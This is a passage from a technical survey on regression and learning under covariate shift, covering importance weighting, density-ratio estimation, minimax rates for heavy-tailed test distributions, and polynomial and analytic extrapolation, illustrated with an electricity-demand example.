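Weighting is not always necessary, even when the ratio is unbounded. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* gives conditions under which a fit to the source data alone has nearly the same error on the target. If large values of w become exponentially rare under P, the target error is at most the source error times a factor of order log n, plus a small remainder. Two shifted normal distributions meet only a weaker condition, under which the factor grows more slowly than any power of n. In the paper's simulations, the unweighted fit sometimes beat the weighted fit even when the weights came from the true ratio. These results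 describe how quickly errors shrink but leave the constants unspecified, so the utility can't use them to calculate how large its error will be after ten years.

### When the model is too simple

The case for weighting all examples equally depends on the model being well-specified. Ge and colleagues show that when it is not, maximum likelihood can fail to find the best available model, however much data it has, in cases where weighted maximum likelihood finds it.

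Suppose demand is exactly x², 2% of the record is evenly spread hot days, and the utility fits a straight line. With equal weights, the line is nearly flat because ordinary days make up 98% of the data. It predicts about 0.47 at a temperature of 1.25, where demand is 1.56, and its root-mean-square error over the hot days is about 1.2. With importance weights, the utility fits only the hot days and gets a line with slope 2.5. The line's error on those days is about 0.02, because a parabola is almost straight over so short a range. Noise would add to this error, since the weighted line is fitted to only 73 days. The weighting is still clearly worth it here, though a parabola fitted with equal weights would do even better.

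The guarantees for the weighted fit are weaker. Ge and colleagues prove an upper bound that requires a bounded density ratio, and their proof that weighting is optimal covers only specially constructed problems. They also argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant because today's very large models can express almost any rule. However, their main theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, and a network that can fit its training data in many ways has many minima.

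### Estimating the ratio

The analyst usually has to estimate w from unlabelled training and test inputs. Tian shows that errors in the weights can add to the bound on the target error in proportion to their average size. Estimating p and q separately and dividing works poorly where p is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. The ratio can also be much simpler than either density, for instance when only one of many features has shifted.

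Other methods therefore estimate the ratio directly. One of those in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* looks for the function f that minimises

(average of f² over training inputs) − 2 × (average of f over test inputs).

Up to a constant, this is the mean squared difference between f and w on the training inputs, so f = w minimizes it. The method uses a neural network for f and caps its output at a level that rises slightly faster than log n. It converges at close to the best possible rate even when the ratio is unbounded, provided the ratio is smooth and its large values are exponentially rare under P.

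*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* requires less of the tail. It assumes only that the average of some power of w higher than the second is finite. Its method has three steps:

1. Estimate the relative density ratio φ = q/(αq + (1 − α)p), which compares the test density with a mixture of the two densities. It can never exceed 1/α, however large w is.
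2. Cap the estimate slightly below 1/α.
3. Convert it back with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ).

The cap is there because the last step is very sensitive near the maximum. With α = ½, a true ratio of 125 corresponds to φ ≈ 1.984. An estimate of 1.99, only 0.3% too high, converts back to a ratio of 199. The resulting weights give near-optimal regression for a certain range of smoothness, provided the number of unlabelled inputs grows fast enough with the number of labelled ones. The theory doesn't cover the record that thins out steadily to zero, because even its average of w² is infinite.

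Another approach makes errors in the weights matter less. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, analyse a method that combines estimated weights ŵ with a preliminary regression f̂₀. It chooses the model f that minimises

average over training data of ŵ(x)·[(y − f(x))² − (f̂₀(x) − f(x))²] + average over test inputs of (f̂₀(x) − f(x))².

The last term treats the preliminary predictions as test labels, and the first uses real labels to correct them. An error in ŵ has little effect if f̂₀ is accurate, because the two squares in the bracket then differ by little more than noise. If ŵ is accurate, the correction removes the errors of f̂₀. Lee and Ma prove a finite-sample bound on the target error whose first term is four times the product of the two root-mean-square errors. If both errors are 0.1, that term is 0.04. The remaining terms shrink as the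 samples grow, but they increase with the maximum of ŵ, so very large weights still loosen the bound. The theorem also assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and that the outputs are bounded.

In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Blasiok (2026) focus on a simpler task that many learning problems share. They estimate the average of an unknown bounded function over the test distribution, using unlabelled test inputs and the function's values at training inputs. If the function is a model's loss, this average is the model's target error. They give several algorithms with guarantees on both sample size and running time.

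### Networks that fit their training data exactly

Reweighting changes how much each training error counts, so it has little effect when a model makes no training errors. If a network reproduces every training output exactly, its squared error is zero on each example and remains zero when multiplied by a weight of 50.

Classification networks usually train on a loss that approaches zero without reaching it, so the outcome was less obvious. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found across a range of architectures and datasets that importance weights influence a network early in training. The effect then fades with further passes through the data, as long as the network can separate the training data perfectly. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) or using batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, restored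 some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton were unhappy with this remedy because practitioners have no way to know how strong the penalty should be to produce the intended weighting.

Later work qualified the finding. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) argues that good weights still improve a network's performance when training stops after a finite number of steps, as all real training does. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the fading of the weights' effect to the standard loss functions, not to the size of the networks. These losses fall exponentially with the margin, which measures how decisively the network classifies an example correctly. A weight of 50 therefore has the same effect as reducing the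 margin by log 50, or about 3.9. Margins keep growing during training, so this fixed reduction matters less and less. If the loss instead falls as a power of the margin, the same weight has the effect of dividing the margin by a constant, which still matters when the margin is large.

Wang and colleagues report that such losses restore the effect of the weights in overparameterised models. They prove an advantage for linear models under label shift, in which the mix of labels changes, so the proof has little direct bearing on rare inputs. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes another proposal, importance tempering, whose developers also report success with overparameterised networks. Even where the weights affect the fit, they can only rebalance the examples in the training set.

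### No overlap, no weights

When P covers only part of Q, the change of measure accounts for only part of the target error. In the record that stops at 1.45, w averages 0.9 under P instead of 1 because a tenth of test days fall above 1.45. The weighted loss provides no information about the error on those days.

In the original demand example, there are no hot days on record, so the missing share is the whole target. Every training day has zero weight, so the weighted loss is zero for every model and cannot be used to rank them. No finite B exists, and the weight ratio is 0 for every ε. Tian describes an infinite density ratio as "not fixable in general".

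Software that estimates the ratio may still return positive weights. A smooth classifier trained to tell ordinary days from hot ones would give the largest weights to the hottest days on record, and rescaling the weights to average 1 would hide the problem. Suppose the utility fits a line to days very close to 1. If demand follows x², the line has a slope of about 2 and predicts about 2 at a temperature of 1.5, close to the true 2.25. If demand instead stays at 1 on hotter days, the same line is too high by about 1. In both cases the prediction above 1 comes from extending the line, which the density ratio does not justify.

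Unweighted maximum likelihood can keep its guarantee even when the source and target inputs don't overlap. In one example from Ge and colleagues, the source inputs lie on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, and the target inputs lie on the same sphere moved a distance r in a direction that doesn't affect the labels. Any points the two spheres share have probability zero. The excess error is still of order (d + r²)/n, up to a logarithmic factor, because the true rule is known to be a logistic regression and the source data determine all of its parameters.

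## Learning rates when test inputs have a heavier tail than training inputs

When the supports overlap but the density ratio has no upper limit, enough data will still reduce the target error to any level. The amount needed depends on how quickly the training density falls compared with the test density.

Statisticians express how quickly the error falls as a minimax rate. They take the largest error a method can make on any rule in a function class, find the method for which this is smallest, and ask how it shrinks as the sample size n grows. The classes in this section limit how quickly the rule can change. A rule f is Hölder smooth with exponent β, between 0 and 1, if there is a constant L such that

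|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|^β

for every pair of inputs. If β is 1 and the input is temperature, demand changes by at most L per degree. A smaller β allows sharper changes over short distances, and versions with β above 1 limit the rule's derivatives as well.

One way to learn such a rule is to predict demand at x by averaging the training outputs within a distance h of x. Days that far away can differ from x by up to L·h^β, which adds up to L²h^(2β) to the squared error. The window contains about n·p(x)·h^d training days, up to a constant, where d is the number of input variables, so noise adds an amount proportional to 1/(n·p(x)·h^d). A wider window reduces the noise but brings in less similar days. The best compromise has a squared error of order

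(n·p(x))^(−r), where r = 2β/(2β + d).

With no shift and inputs spread evenly over a bounded region, the target error falls like n^(−r), and no method has a better worst-case rate. For β = d = 1, r is 2/3, and halving the squared error takes 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, times as much data. With ten input variables and the same β, r is 1/6, and halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

Covariate shift raises test error through the density p(x) in this formula. The error is largest where training days are scarce, and the test distribution may put much of its probability there.

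### Measuring transfer on a bounded range

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, compare how much probability P and Q put in small balls. With one input, a ball is just the interval of points within h of some x. The pair has transfer exponent γ if there is a positive constant C such that

P(ball) ≥ C · h^γ · Q(ball)

for every ball centred on a possible test input. The smallest such γ is the one that matters, and a small γ means easy transfer.

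A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0. The record in which the density of hot days falls linearly to zero at 1.5 gives γ = 1, because the interval of width h ending at 1.5 contains a share of test days proportional to h but a share of training days proportional to h². If some test inputs lie outside the training support, γ is infinite.

Kpotufe and Martinet's theorems bound the excess error over the best possible yes-or-no classifier. With one input variable, evenly spread test inputs, and a probability of "yes" that has β = 1 and may be close to one half anywhere, the worst-case excess error falls like n^(−1/(3 + γ)). Halving it takes 8 times as much data when the ratio is bounded (γ = 0) and 16 times as much for the steadily thinning record (γ = 1). The lower bound applies even to a learner who knows P and Q exactly, so unlabelled test inputs cannot improve this rate.

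The transfer exponent depends on the worst ball, even if few test inputs lie near it. A similarity measure from 2022 instead averages 1/P(ball of radius h around x) over the test inputs x. This average suits regression because the variance of a local average is about 1/(n·P(ball)), so the mean variance over test inputs is about the similarity measure divided by n. If the measure grows like h^(−α) as h shrinks, the best choice of h gives a squared error of order n^(−2β/(2β + α)).

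For the steadily thinning record with β = 1, the transfer exponent gives a regression rate of n^(−1/2), while the similarity measure gives n^(−2/3) up to a logarithmic factor, which is the rate without any shift. Poor coverage near 1.5 adds little to the error because so few test days lie there.

### Tails with no upper limit

Neither measure works well once the inputs are unbounded. Suppose that on days above 30 °C, the number of degrees above 30, x, is exponentially distributed, with density a·exp(−ax) in training and b·exp(−bx) at test time. The means are 1/a and 1/b, so if the average excess is 2 °C in training and 4 °C at test time, then a = 0.5 and b = 0.25. The ratio of test density to training density is about 6 at 40 °C and 74 at 50 °C, and it keeps growing with temperature. Real temperatures presumably have a limit, but a temperature record may not show where it is.

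As x grows, the probability of an interval of fixed width falls like exp(−ax) under P and more slowly, like exp(−bx), under Q. Their ratio approaches zero, so no constant C works and the transfer exponent is infinite. Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, point out that both measures become infinite when the target has the heavier tail. In this example the similarity measure is infinite even if a = b.

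The training data are clearly useful here, even though the value is infinite. With 10,000 independent training readings, the expected number per degree falls to one at about 47 °C, and only 1.4% of test days are hotter than that. With a million readings, that temperature rises to 56 °C and the share of hotter test days falls to 0.14%. In general, this share shrinks like n^(−b/a). The learner has almost no data for these days, so its error on them does not shrink, and the overall target error cannot fall faster than n^(−b/a).

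### The transfer function

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, turns this reasoning into a general theory. The transfer function is

T(γ) = average of p(x)^(−γ) over test inputs x.

T(γ) is large when the test distribution Q puts a lot of probability where the training distribution P is thin. The share of test inputs at which the training density p(x) is below t is at most T(γ)·t^γ. The integrability index γ\* is the largest γ up to which T stays finite. A large γ\* means easy transfer, unlike a large transfer exponent, which means hard transfer.

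For the two exponential distributions,

T(γ) = a^(−γ) · b/(b − aγ)

as long as γ is below b/a, and T is infinite from there on. So γ\* = b/a.

Zamolodtchikov proves that a learner with only training data can achieve a target error of order

n^(−min(γ\*, r)),

up to logarithmic factors. If γ\* is at least r, the tail does not slow the rate at all. In the demand example with β = d = 1, this holds as long as the average excess at test time is no more than 1.5 times the average in training. Beyond that point, the tail sets the rate.

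| Target decay rate b | Average test excess, relative to training | Squared error falls like | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| a/2 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| a/4 | 4 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| a/10 | 10 | n^(−1/10) | about 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

The guarantee in the last row is of no practical use. Even in the milder rows, the utility would have to know b/a, and estimating it from a handful of very hot readings calls for extreme-value models.

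If the training and test supports are disjoint, p(x) is zero at every test input, so T(γ) is infinite for every positive γ and γ\* = 0. The formula then gives n⁰, which doesn't shrink as n grows. The index is also zero even if only a fixed share of test days falls outside the training support.

Adding input variables can lower r without changing γ\*. If ten independent variables all shift from decay rate a to decay rate b, T(γ) is the tenth power of its value for one variable, so it is finite for the same values of γ, and γ\* is still b/a. Since r drops from 2/3 to 1/6, the tail limits the rate only if b is below a/6. But learning is already very slow without a shift, and the constant in front of the rate can be much larger.

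Very heavy tails can slow learning even when P and Q are the same. The density of a Pareto distribution falls as x^(−(α + 1)) instead of exponentially. For a source with parameter α_P and a target with parameter α_Q, γ\* is α_Q/(α_P + 1). If both parameters are 1, γ\* is 1/2, below the 2/3 that smoothness alone would allow. Zamolodtchikov uses Pareto distributions to prove a matching lower bound, so no method can beat these rates in the worst case.

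### The local mass assumption

The theorem applies only if the density at x closely reflects how much data lies near x. For every x in the support and every radius h up to 1, the probability of the ball of radius h around x must lie between p(x)·h^d/θ and θ·p(x)·h^d, where θ is a fixed constant. Exponential distributions meet this condition because moving one unit changes their density by at most a fixed factor. Normal distributions fail it because that factor keeps growing farther into the tail. A standard normal density is about 90 times lower at 5 than at 4, and about 13,000 times lower at 10 than at 9.

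The assumption also excludes densities that fall to zero at a point, including the record that thins out towards 1.5, and the formula can give too slow a rate for them. If the density of hot days is proportional to the square of the distance to 1.5, γ\* is 1/2, but Zamolodtchikov cites a result for such power laws that gives n^(−3/5) when β = 1. The thin region is a narrow strip next to well-covered temperatures, so a learner can use data from those temperatures. In an unbounded tail, the nearest training day may be many degrees away. Zamolodtchikov expects the transfer function to remain useful under weaker assumptions, but suggests that the rate would also have to depend on some further quantity.

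### Using fewer neighbours in the tail

A form of nearest-neighbour regression achieves these rates. It predicts the output at x by averaging the outputs of the k training inputs closest to x, where k varies with x.

1. Measure the distance R from x to its ℓ-th nearest training input, with ℓ of order log n, and estimate the density at x as ℓ/(n·R^d).
2. Set k in proportion to (n × estimated density)^r, with a logarithmic correction, and keep it between about log n and n.
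3. Average the outputs of the k nearest training inputs.

The density estimate is noisy because ℓ is small, but it only has to be right to within a constant factor. In the demand example with 10,000 readings, k is about 290 at 30 °C, 55 at 35 °C and 10 at 40 °C, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A single k for all temperatures is a compromise, because a large k includes neighbours that are too far away in the tail, while a small k leaves avoidable noise where data are plentiful. Using a forerunner of γ\*, Zamolodtchikov and Hang guarantee an exponent of γ/(γ + 1) for a fixed k and γ for a varying one, both capped at r. Under these guarantees, halving the error when b = a/2 takes 8 times as much data with a fixed k and 4 times as much with a varying k. The varying k has the better guarantee even when b = a, with an exponent of 2/3 against 1/2.

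The method does not require a, b or γ\*, but it does require r and therefore β, which the utility would have to assume.

### What a few target labels add

Suppose the utility also has m demand readings from the test distribution, perhaps from the first summers of a warmer climate. Training on these readings alone gives an error of order m^(−2/3) in the exponential example, because the training and test distributions are then the same.

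If b = a/2 and we ignore constants and logarithms, 10,000 training readings give an error of 0.01, as do 1,000 target readings. If b = a/10, 10,000 training readings give the same error as about 4 target readings. The ignored constants matter a great deal in a sample of 4, but the formula still shows how little the training data help when the tails differ so much.

In many cases, combining the samples gives the same rate as using the better one alone. Zamolodtchikov finds an exception. In the exponential example, it occurs when b is below r·a and m lies between n^(b/a) and n. For b = a/2 and β = d = 1, the error is then of order (n·m)^(−1/3). With n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, this is about 0.0046, less than half the error from either sample alone. Adding fewer than 100 target readings would not improve on the rate from the training data alone.

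The gain comes from each sample filling in the temperatures where the other has fewer readings. In the demand example, the 10,000 training readings are denser up to about 42 °C, and the 1,000 target readings are denser above that. Zamolodtchikov's estimator chooses a number of neighbours separately from each sample, so the denser sample gets more weight at each temperature. The proofs also hold if the second sample comes from a third distribution, so the utility could use readings from a hotter region, provided that demand there follows the same rule.

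Earlier theory did not show this gain. According to Zamolodtchikov, the class of distributions behind the similarity measure includes very irregular ones, which determine the worst case. Kpotufe and Martinet's classification rates likewise match, up to a constant, the better of the rates given by the two samples. For β = d = 1 and γ = 1, target labels start to improve the rate considerably once they number more than about n^(3/4), which is again 1,000 for n = 10,000.

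If labels are expensive, it also matters which test inputs are labelled. Kpotufe and Martinet adapt a procedure that starts with the labelled training inputs and finds the 2k nearest neighbours of each test input. It requests a label for that test input only if fewer than k of those neighbours are already in the set used for learning. It therefore requests labels where the training data are sparse, and requests none if the training sample is large enough.

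### Test inputs close to a low-dimensional surface

The density ratio can also be unbounded because test inputs are more concentrated than training inputs. Suppose the utility uses five weather variables that vary freely on ordinary days but move together on extremely hot ones, so that the hot days lie along a curve. If they lie exactly on the curve, they have no density in five dimensions, and the density ratio doesn't exist. The transfer exponent is still defined, and Kpotufe and Martinet show that it equals the difference in dimension, which is 4 here. Training on the curve and testing on the full space gives an infinite exponent.

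Real inputs would only lie near such a curve. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* studies test inputs within a distance ρ of a d-dimensional surface, while training inputs fill a D-dimensional space. The effective sample size is

n_eff = n^((2β + d)/(2β + D)) + m,

and the rate changes form when ρ is around n_eff^(−1/(2β + d)). Below that threshold, the squared error at a test point is of order n_eff^(−2β/(2β + d)), just as if the inputs lay exactly on the surface. Above it, the error is of order (n + m·ρ^(d − D))^(−2β/(2β + D)).

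With D = 5, d = 1 and β = 1, a million training readings count for only about 370 target readings. Adding 630 target readings brings n_eff to about 1,000 and puts the threshold near 0.1, on a scale where each variable runs from −1 to 1 on the test days. If the hot days stay closer to the curve than that, the error is about 0.01, compared with 0.019 from the training data alone. If they stray as far as 0.3, the error is again about 0.019, so the target readings have added almost nothing. (These figures also ignore constants.)

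The method behind these results fits a low-degree polynomial around each test point instead of taking a plain average, so it can benefit from β above 1. The learner doesn't need to know β or d in advance. Below the threshold, a version that estimates both from the data has a rate that is worse by only a logarithmic factor.

### Estimating an average

Sometimes the utility needs only one number, such as average demand over future hot days, instead of a prediction for each temperature. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, analyses a simple estimator for this task. It gives each test input the output of its nearest training input and then averages these borrowed outputs. If the nearest training input is too far away, it uses zero instead. For a bounded rule and m unlabelled test inputs, the squared error of the estimated average is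 at most a constant times

1/m + 1/n + n^(−min(1, 2β/d)).

With one or two input variables, β = 1, and plenty of test inputs, doubling the training data halves the error. One neighbour is enough because the noise in individual outputs cancels in the final average. Using more neighbours would add bias without improving the rate.

This guarantee requires the average of w² under P and the transfer function at γ = 1/2 to be finite. Viel summarises this as allowing the target tail to be heavier than the source tail, but not twice as heavy. For exponential distributions this means b > a/2. If b = 0.6a, halving the error takes twice as much data for the average and about 3.2 times as much for the whole function.

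The results also cover normal distributions if the target variance is less than twice the source variance. The means can differ by any amount without changing the rate, but a large difference makes the constants worse.

When the target tail is heavier than this, estimating an average also becomes slow. Viel proves a lower bound of order n^(−γ), up to logarithms, over distributions for which the integral of q²/p^γ is bounded, with γ between 0 and 1. For exponential distributions, that integral is finite when γ is below 2b/a. At b = a/10, halving the error therefore takes about 32 times as much data, compared with about 1,000 times for the whole function. The exponent is twice as large for the average as for the whole function because of how missing data affect each error. If the data miss a share u of the test days, the function's squared error averaged over all days is of order u. The estimated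 average is off by order u, so its squared error is of order u².

The lower bound holds however many bounded derivatives the rule has. The same limit appears in min(γ\*, r), because a higher β raises r but not γ\*. With one input and b = a/2, smoothness beyond β = 1/2 doesn't improve the rate.

Most of these theorems also assume that the rule is bounded, whereas demand might keep rising with temperature. Viel finds that letting the rule grow like a power of x changes the conditions when the tails are Pareto, but not when they are exponential. With a source parameter of 3 and a bounded rule, the guarantee holds for any target parameter above 2, so the target may have a somewhat heavier tail than the source. If demand rises in proportion to x, the target parameter must be above 3, so the target's tail can no longer be heavier.

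## Extrapolating beyond the training range with linear, polynomial and smooth functions

The learning rates for thin tails rely on at least a few training days near most test days. The original demand example has none, so any guarantee depends on how strictly the function class limits a rule's values above 1, given its values on [−1, 1].

### A limit on the slope

The Lipschitz condition, which is Hölder smoothness with β = 1, is a weak limit of this kind. It means that demand changes by at most L per unit of temperature. On a day δ hotter than the hottest on record, demand can lie anywhere from f\*(1) − Lδ to f\*(1) + Lδ. One rule that matches the whole record reaches the top of this range and another reaches the bottom, so by the two-rule argument no forecast has a worst-case error below Lδ. Forecasting f\*(1) for every hotter day achieves exactly this error. A longer record improves the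 estimate of f\*(1) but does not narrow the range.

If demand follows x², its slope is 2 at the hottest recorded temperature and 3 at a temperature of 1.5, so L must be at least 3. With L = 3, demand at 1.5 could be anywhere between −0.5 and 2.5. The worst-case error is 1.5, which is more than the difference in demand between the mildest and hottest days on record. A utility that set L to 2, the steepest slope in its records, would get a range of 0 to 2 and miss the true value of 2.25.

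Limiting how fast the slope can change gives a tighter bound than limiting the slope itself, at least close to the record. If the slope changes by at most K per unit of temperature, demand at a temperature of 1 + δ stays within Kδ²/2 of the tangent line at 1. With K = 2, this bound is 0.01 at a temperature of 1.1 and 0.25 at 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 1.5 for the Lipschitz condition with L = 3. But the utility also has to know the slope at 1, which is harder to estimate than demand because there are data on only one side.

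### Straight lines

Disjoint supports do little harm if the rule is a straight line. Suppose demand is exactly linear in temperature, as it might be in a region that needs cooling all year, and n training days are spread evenly over [−1, 1]. If the noise has variance σ², the fitted line at temperature x has a variance of about

(σ²/n) · (1 + 3x²).

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the line's height at the centre of the record, and the 3x² from uncertainty about its slope. The variance at x = 1.5 is 7.75 times the variance at the centre, but less than twice the variance at x = 1. With ten years of data and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the fitted line at x = 1.5 is typically off by about 0.005.

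For several input variables, let x be the vector of inputs, including a constant 1. Write S for the average of xxᵀ over training inputs and T for its average over test inputs. The least-squares fit then has an average squared error on the target of about

σ² · Tr(S⁻¹T) / n,

which is Ge and colleagues' general formula applied to linear regression. In the demand example the trace is 2 for the training days and 5.75 for the hot days, so the squared error is about 2.9 times as large on the hot days, even though the density ratio is infinite there.

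The same formula covers large shifts in many dimensions. In one of their examples, the source is a standard normal distribution and the target is a normal distribution with a different mean. With 100 features, moving the mean by a distance of 10 only doubles the error, although the average squared density ratio is about 3 × 10⁴³. But their guarantee needs a sample of order 265,000 in this case, ignoring constants and logarithms.

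The trace becomes large when test inputs vary in a direction in which training inputs barely vary. Suppose two weather variables, each with variance 1, have a correlation of 0.99 in training and are independent at test time. The trace rises from 2 to about 100. If the correlation in training is exactly 1, S has no inverse, and no amount of training data can separate the effects of the two variables.

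Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, extend the analysis to models with very many features, for which they assume that the true coefficients lie inside a known ellipsoid. After rescaling the coordinates so that the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1, they prove that every method has a worst-case target error of at least

the largest value of Tr(T · (F⁻¹ + nS/σ²)⁻¹),

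where F ranges over positive definite matrices whose trace is at most 1/π². F⁻¹ represents what is known about the coefficients in advance, and nS/σ² what the data add. In a direction where S is zero, the data add nothing. If test inputs vary in that direction, the bound stays above zero however large n is.

The estimator that attains the best worst-case rate is a linear transformation of the best estimator for the source, and the transformation depends on both S and T. An earlier paper, *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (2021), derives essentially the same estimator. This estimator shrinks some coefficients according to how much they matter on the target, whereas ridge regression, the standard way to shrink coefficients, does so based only on how the source inputs vary.

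### Polynomials

Unlike a straight line, a polynomial can describe demand that is high on both cold and hot days, but each additional power gives it another way to bend above 1.

Chebyshev polynomials bound the extrapolation error when the true rule and the fitted model are both polynomials of degree at most k. The first two are T₀(x) = 1 and T₁(x) = x, and each later one is T_(k+1)(x) = 2x·T_k(x) − T_(k−1)(x). On [−1, 1], T_k oscillates between −1 and 1. Outside that interval, its absolute value is at least as large as that of any other polynomial of degree k or less that stays between −1 and 1 inside. So if the rule and the model differ by at most ε across the range of training temperatures, rescaled to [−1, 1], they differ by at most ε·T_k(x) at a hotter temperature x. The error reaches this bound when their difference is ε·T_k. At x = 1.5, each additional degree beyond the second multiplies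 the bound by about 2.6.

The table compares this worst case with the typical effect of noise. It assumes ten years of evenly spread training days, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and a true rule that the polynomial can express, such as x² for degree 2 and above.

| Degree | Worst-case growth from the record to 1.5 | Typical error on the record | Typical error at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
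| 2 | 3.5 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 61.5 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about 7,560 | 0.006 | 24 |

All the models in the table are well-specified, yet the degree-10 forecast is useless at 1.5. T₁₀ has already grown to about 12 at 1.05, less than 1 °C above the hottest recorded day.

Polynomials of degree 10 include all those of degree 2, so the higher degree always fits the training data at least as well, but its forecasts outside the training range can be much worse. At 1.5, its typical error is about 2,000 times the parabola's. Testing on new data from ordinary days would hardly reveal this problem. The root-mean-square error would be 0.1000 for the parabola and 0.1002 for the degree-10 polynomial, because noise accounts for nearly all of both.

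### Analytic functions

The true rule may not be a polynomial of any degree. An analytic function, such as a polynomial, an exponential or a sine wave, is one that equals its Taylor series near every point. Its exact values on any interval determine it everywhere it can be continued, so if the true rule is analytic, perfect data on [−1, 1] would determine demand at 1.5.

Real data contain errors, so knowing that a function is analytic does not by itself limit the extrapolation error. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that knowing an analytic function to within ε on one region puts no limit on its value at any point outside, however small ε is. For example, adding ε·T_k to the rule, where T_k is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree k, changes demand by at most ε within the record, but the change at 1.5 grows without limit as k increases.

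Extrapolation is more reliable if the function also has a known bound. In *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) state the bound in the complex plane, where the input can have an imaginary part. They assume that f is analytic, with absolute value at most Q, inside an ellipse with foci at −1 and 1 whose two half-axes add up to ρ. Then f is a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, and the coefficient of the degree-k polynomial shrinks at least as fast as ρ^(−k). At x = 1.5 the polynomials grow like 2.6^k, so the sum converges if ρ is above 2.6. For a general ρ, extrapolation can reach any x below (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, where the ellipse crosses the real line.

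Their method is an ordinary least-squares polynomial fit to evenly spaced measurements, each accurate to within ε. The choice of degree does the work. It should be about log(Q/ε)/log ρ, and no more than half the square root of the number of measurements. A lower degree leaves out real structure, and a higher one magnifies the measurement errors. Up to logarithmic factors, the error at x is then at most of order

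(Q/(1 − r)) · (ε/Q)^a,

where r = (x + √(x² − 1))/ρ and a = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1))/log ρ. The exponent a falls from 1 at the edge of the record to 0 at the edge of the ellipse.

Suppose ρ = 5, Q = 10 and ε = 0.01. The recommended degree is 4, and a is about 0.40 at 1.5. Making the measurements ten times as accurate reduces the error at 1.5 by a factor of only 2.5. With ρ = 3, the factor is 1.3.

No other method can do better in general. Demanet and Townsend construct a function that stays within ε of zero on [−1, 1], so it cannot be distinguished from zero using measurements accurate to ε, but outside that interval it grows at the same rate as their upper bound.

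The reach can be short even for a smooth function. The curve 1/(1 + x²) is smooth at every real x but becomes infinite at the imaginary points i and −i, which limits ρ to 1 + √2 and the reach to about 1.41. If demand had this shape, the theorem would cover days up to about 43.5 °C but not the 45 °C days in the utility's plan.

In these results ε is a fixed limit on the measurement error, so more measurements stop helping beyond a certain number. Independent random noise does average out, but slowly. At 1.5, each additional degree multiplies the noise by about 2.6, and offsetting that takes about 7 times as much data. If the utility chose the degree to balance the two sources of error when ρ = 5, it would need about 31 times as much data to halve its error at 1.5, compared with 4 times as much for a straight line.

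Trefethen shows that the loss of accuracy depends strongly on the region where the function f is bounded. If f is known on a disc of radius 1 and bounded on a disc of radius R, half the correct digits remain at a distance of √R from the centre. If f is bounded only in a long strip, the number of correct digits falls exponentially with distance along the strip, by a factor of ten for every 1.47 half-widths of the strip. Getting three correct digits at a distance of about 6.3 half-widths requires starting with 45,000. Extrapolating in a chain of short steps, each using the result of the last, divides the number of correct digits by about 26 million over the same distance, compared with about 15,000 for the best possible method.

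### Recovering a density from part of its range

Daskalakis, Kontonis and colleagues (2021) apply similar ideas to probability densities in *A Statistical Taylor Theorem and Extrapolation of Truncated Densities*. They estimate a density over a whole d-dimensional box using samples from only a part S, which occupies at least a share α of the box's volume. A utility might face this problem if its thermometer stopped recording above 36 °C and it wanted to know how often hotter days occur.

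They write the density as proportional to exp(f(x)) and assume that |f| is at most B and that, from some order onwards, every derivative of f of order k has absolute value at most M^k. Their method uses the samples in S to fit a polynomial to f by maximum likelihood, then extends the polynomial to the rest of the box.

Two densities that look alike on S can still differ elsewhere. Daskalakis and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If the logarithms of both densities are polynomials of degree at most k, the distance over the whole box is at most

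(d/α)^O(k)

times the distance on S. This distortion factor grows exponentially with the degree, much as the Chebyshev bound does. However, the condition on the derivatives ensures that some polynomial of degree k approximates f to within about (15Md/k)^(k+1) over the whole box. For large k, that error shrinks faster than any exponential grows, so a high enough degree gives an accurate extrapolation. The condition is stricter than analyticity. It excludes 1/(1 + x²), for example, because that function's derivatives at zero grow like k!.

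For a total variation error of at most ε, the required sample size is

2^Õ(d⁴M/α² + Bd) · (1/ε)^O(d + log(1/α)),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. With everything else fixed, this is only polynomial in 1/ε. But the first factor is enormous unless d and M are small and S covers much of the box. With ten features, d⁴ alone puts 10,000 in the exponent.

In one of their examples, raising the polynomial degree can make extrapolation worse before improving it. The function f is sin(10x) on [0, 1], and the method is given the exact density on [0, ½]. Every degree they show fits almost perfectly on that half. On the other half, degree 10 comes reasonably close and degree 12 is far off. Their theorem bounds the error (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) by exp(W)·W², where W = M^(k+1)/(k+1)!. With M = 10, W is above 1,000 at both degrees, so the bound is too large to be informative. The bound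 falls to about 0.08 at degree 25 and to less than two millionths at degree 30. These figures assume an unlimited sample.

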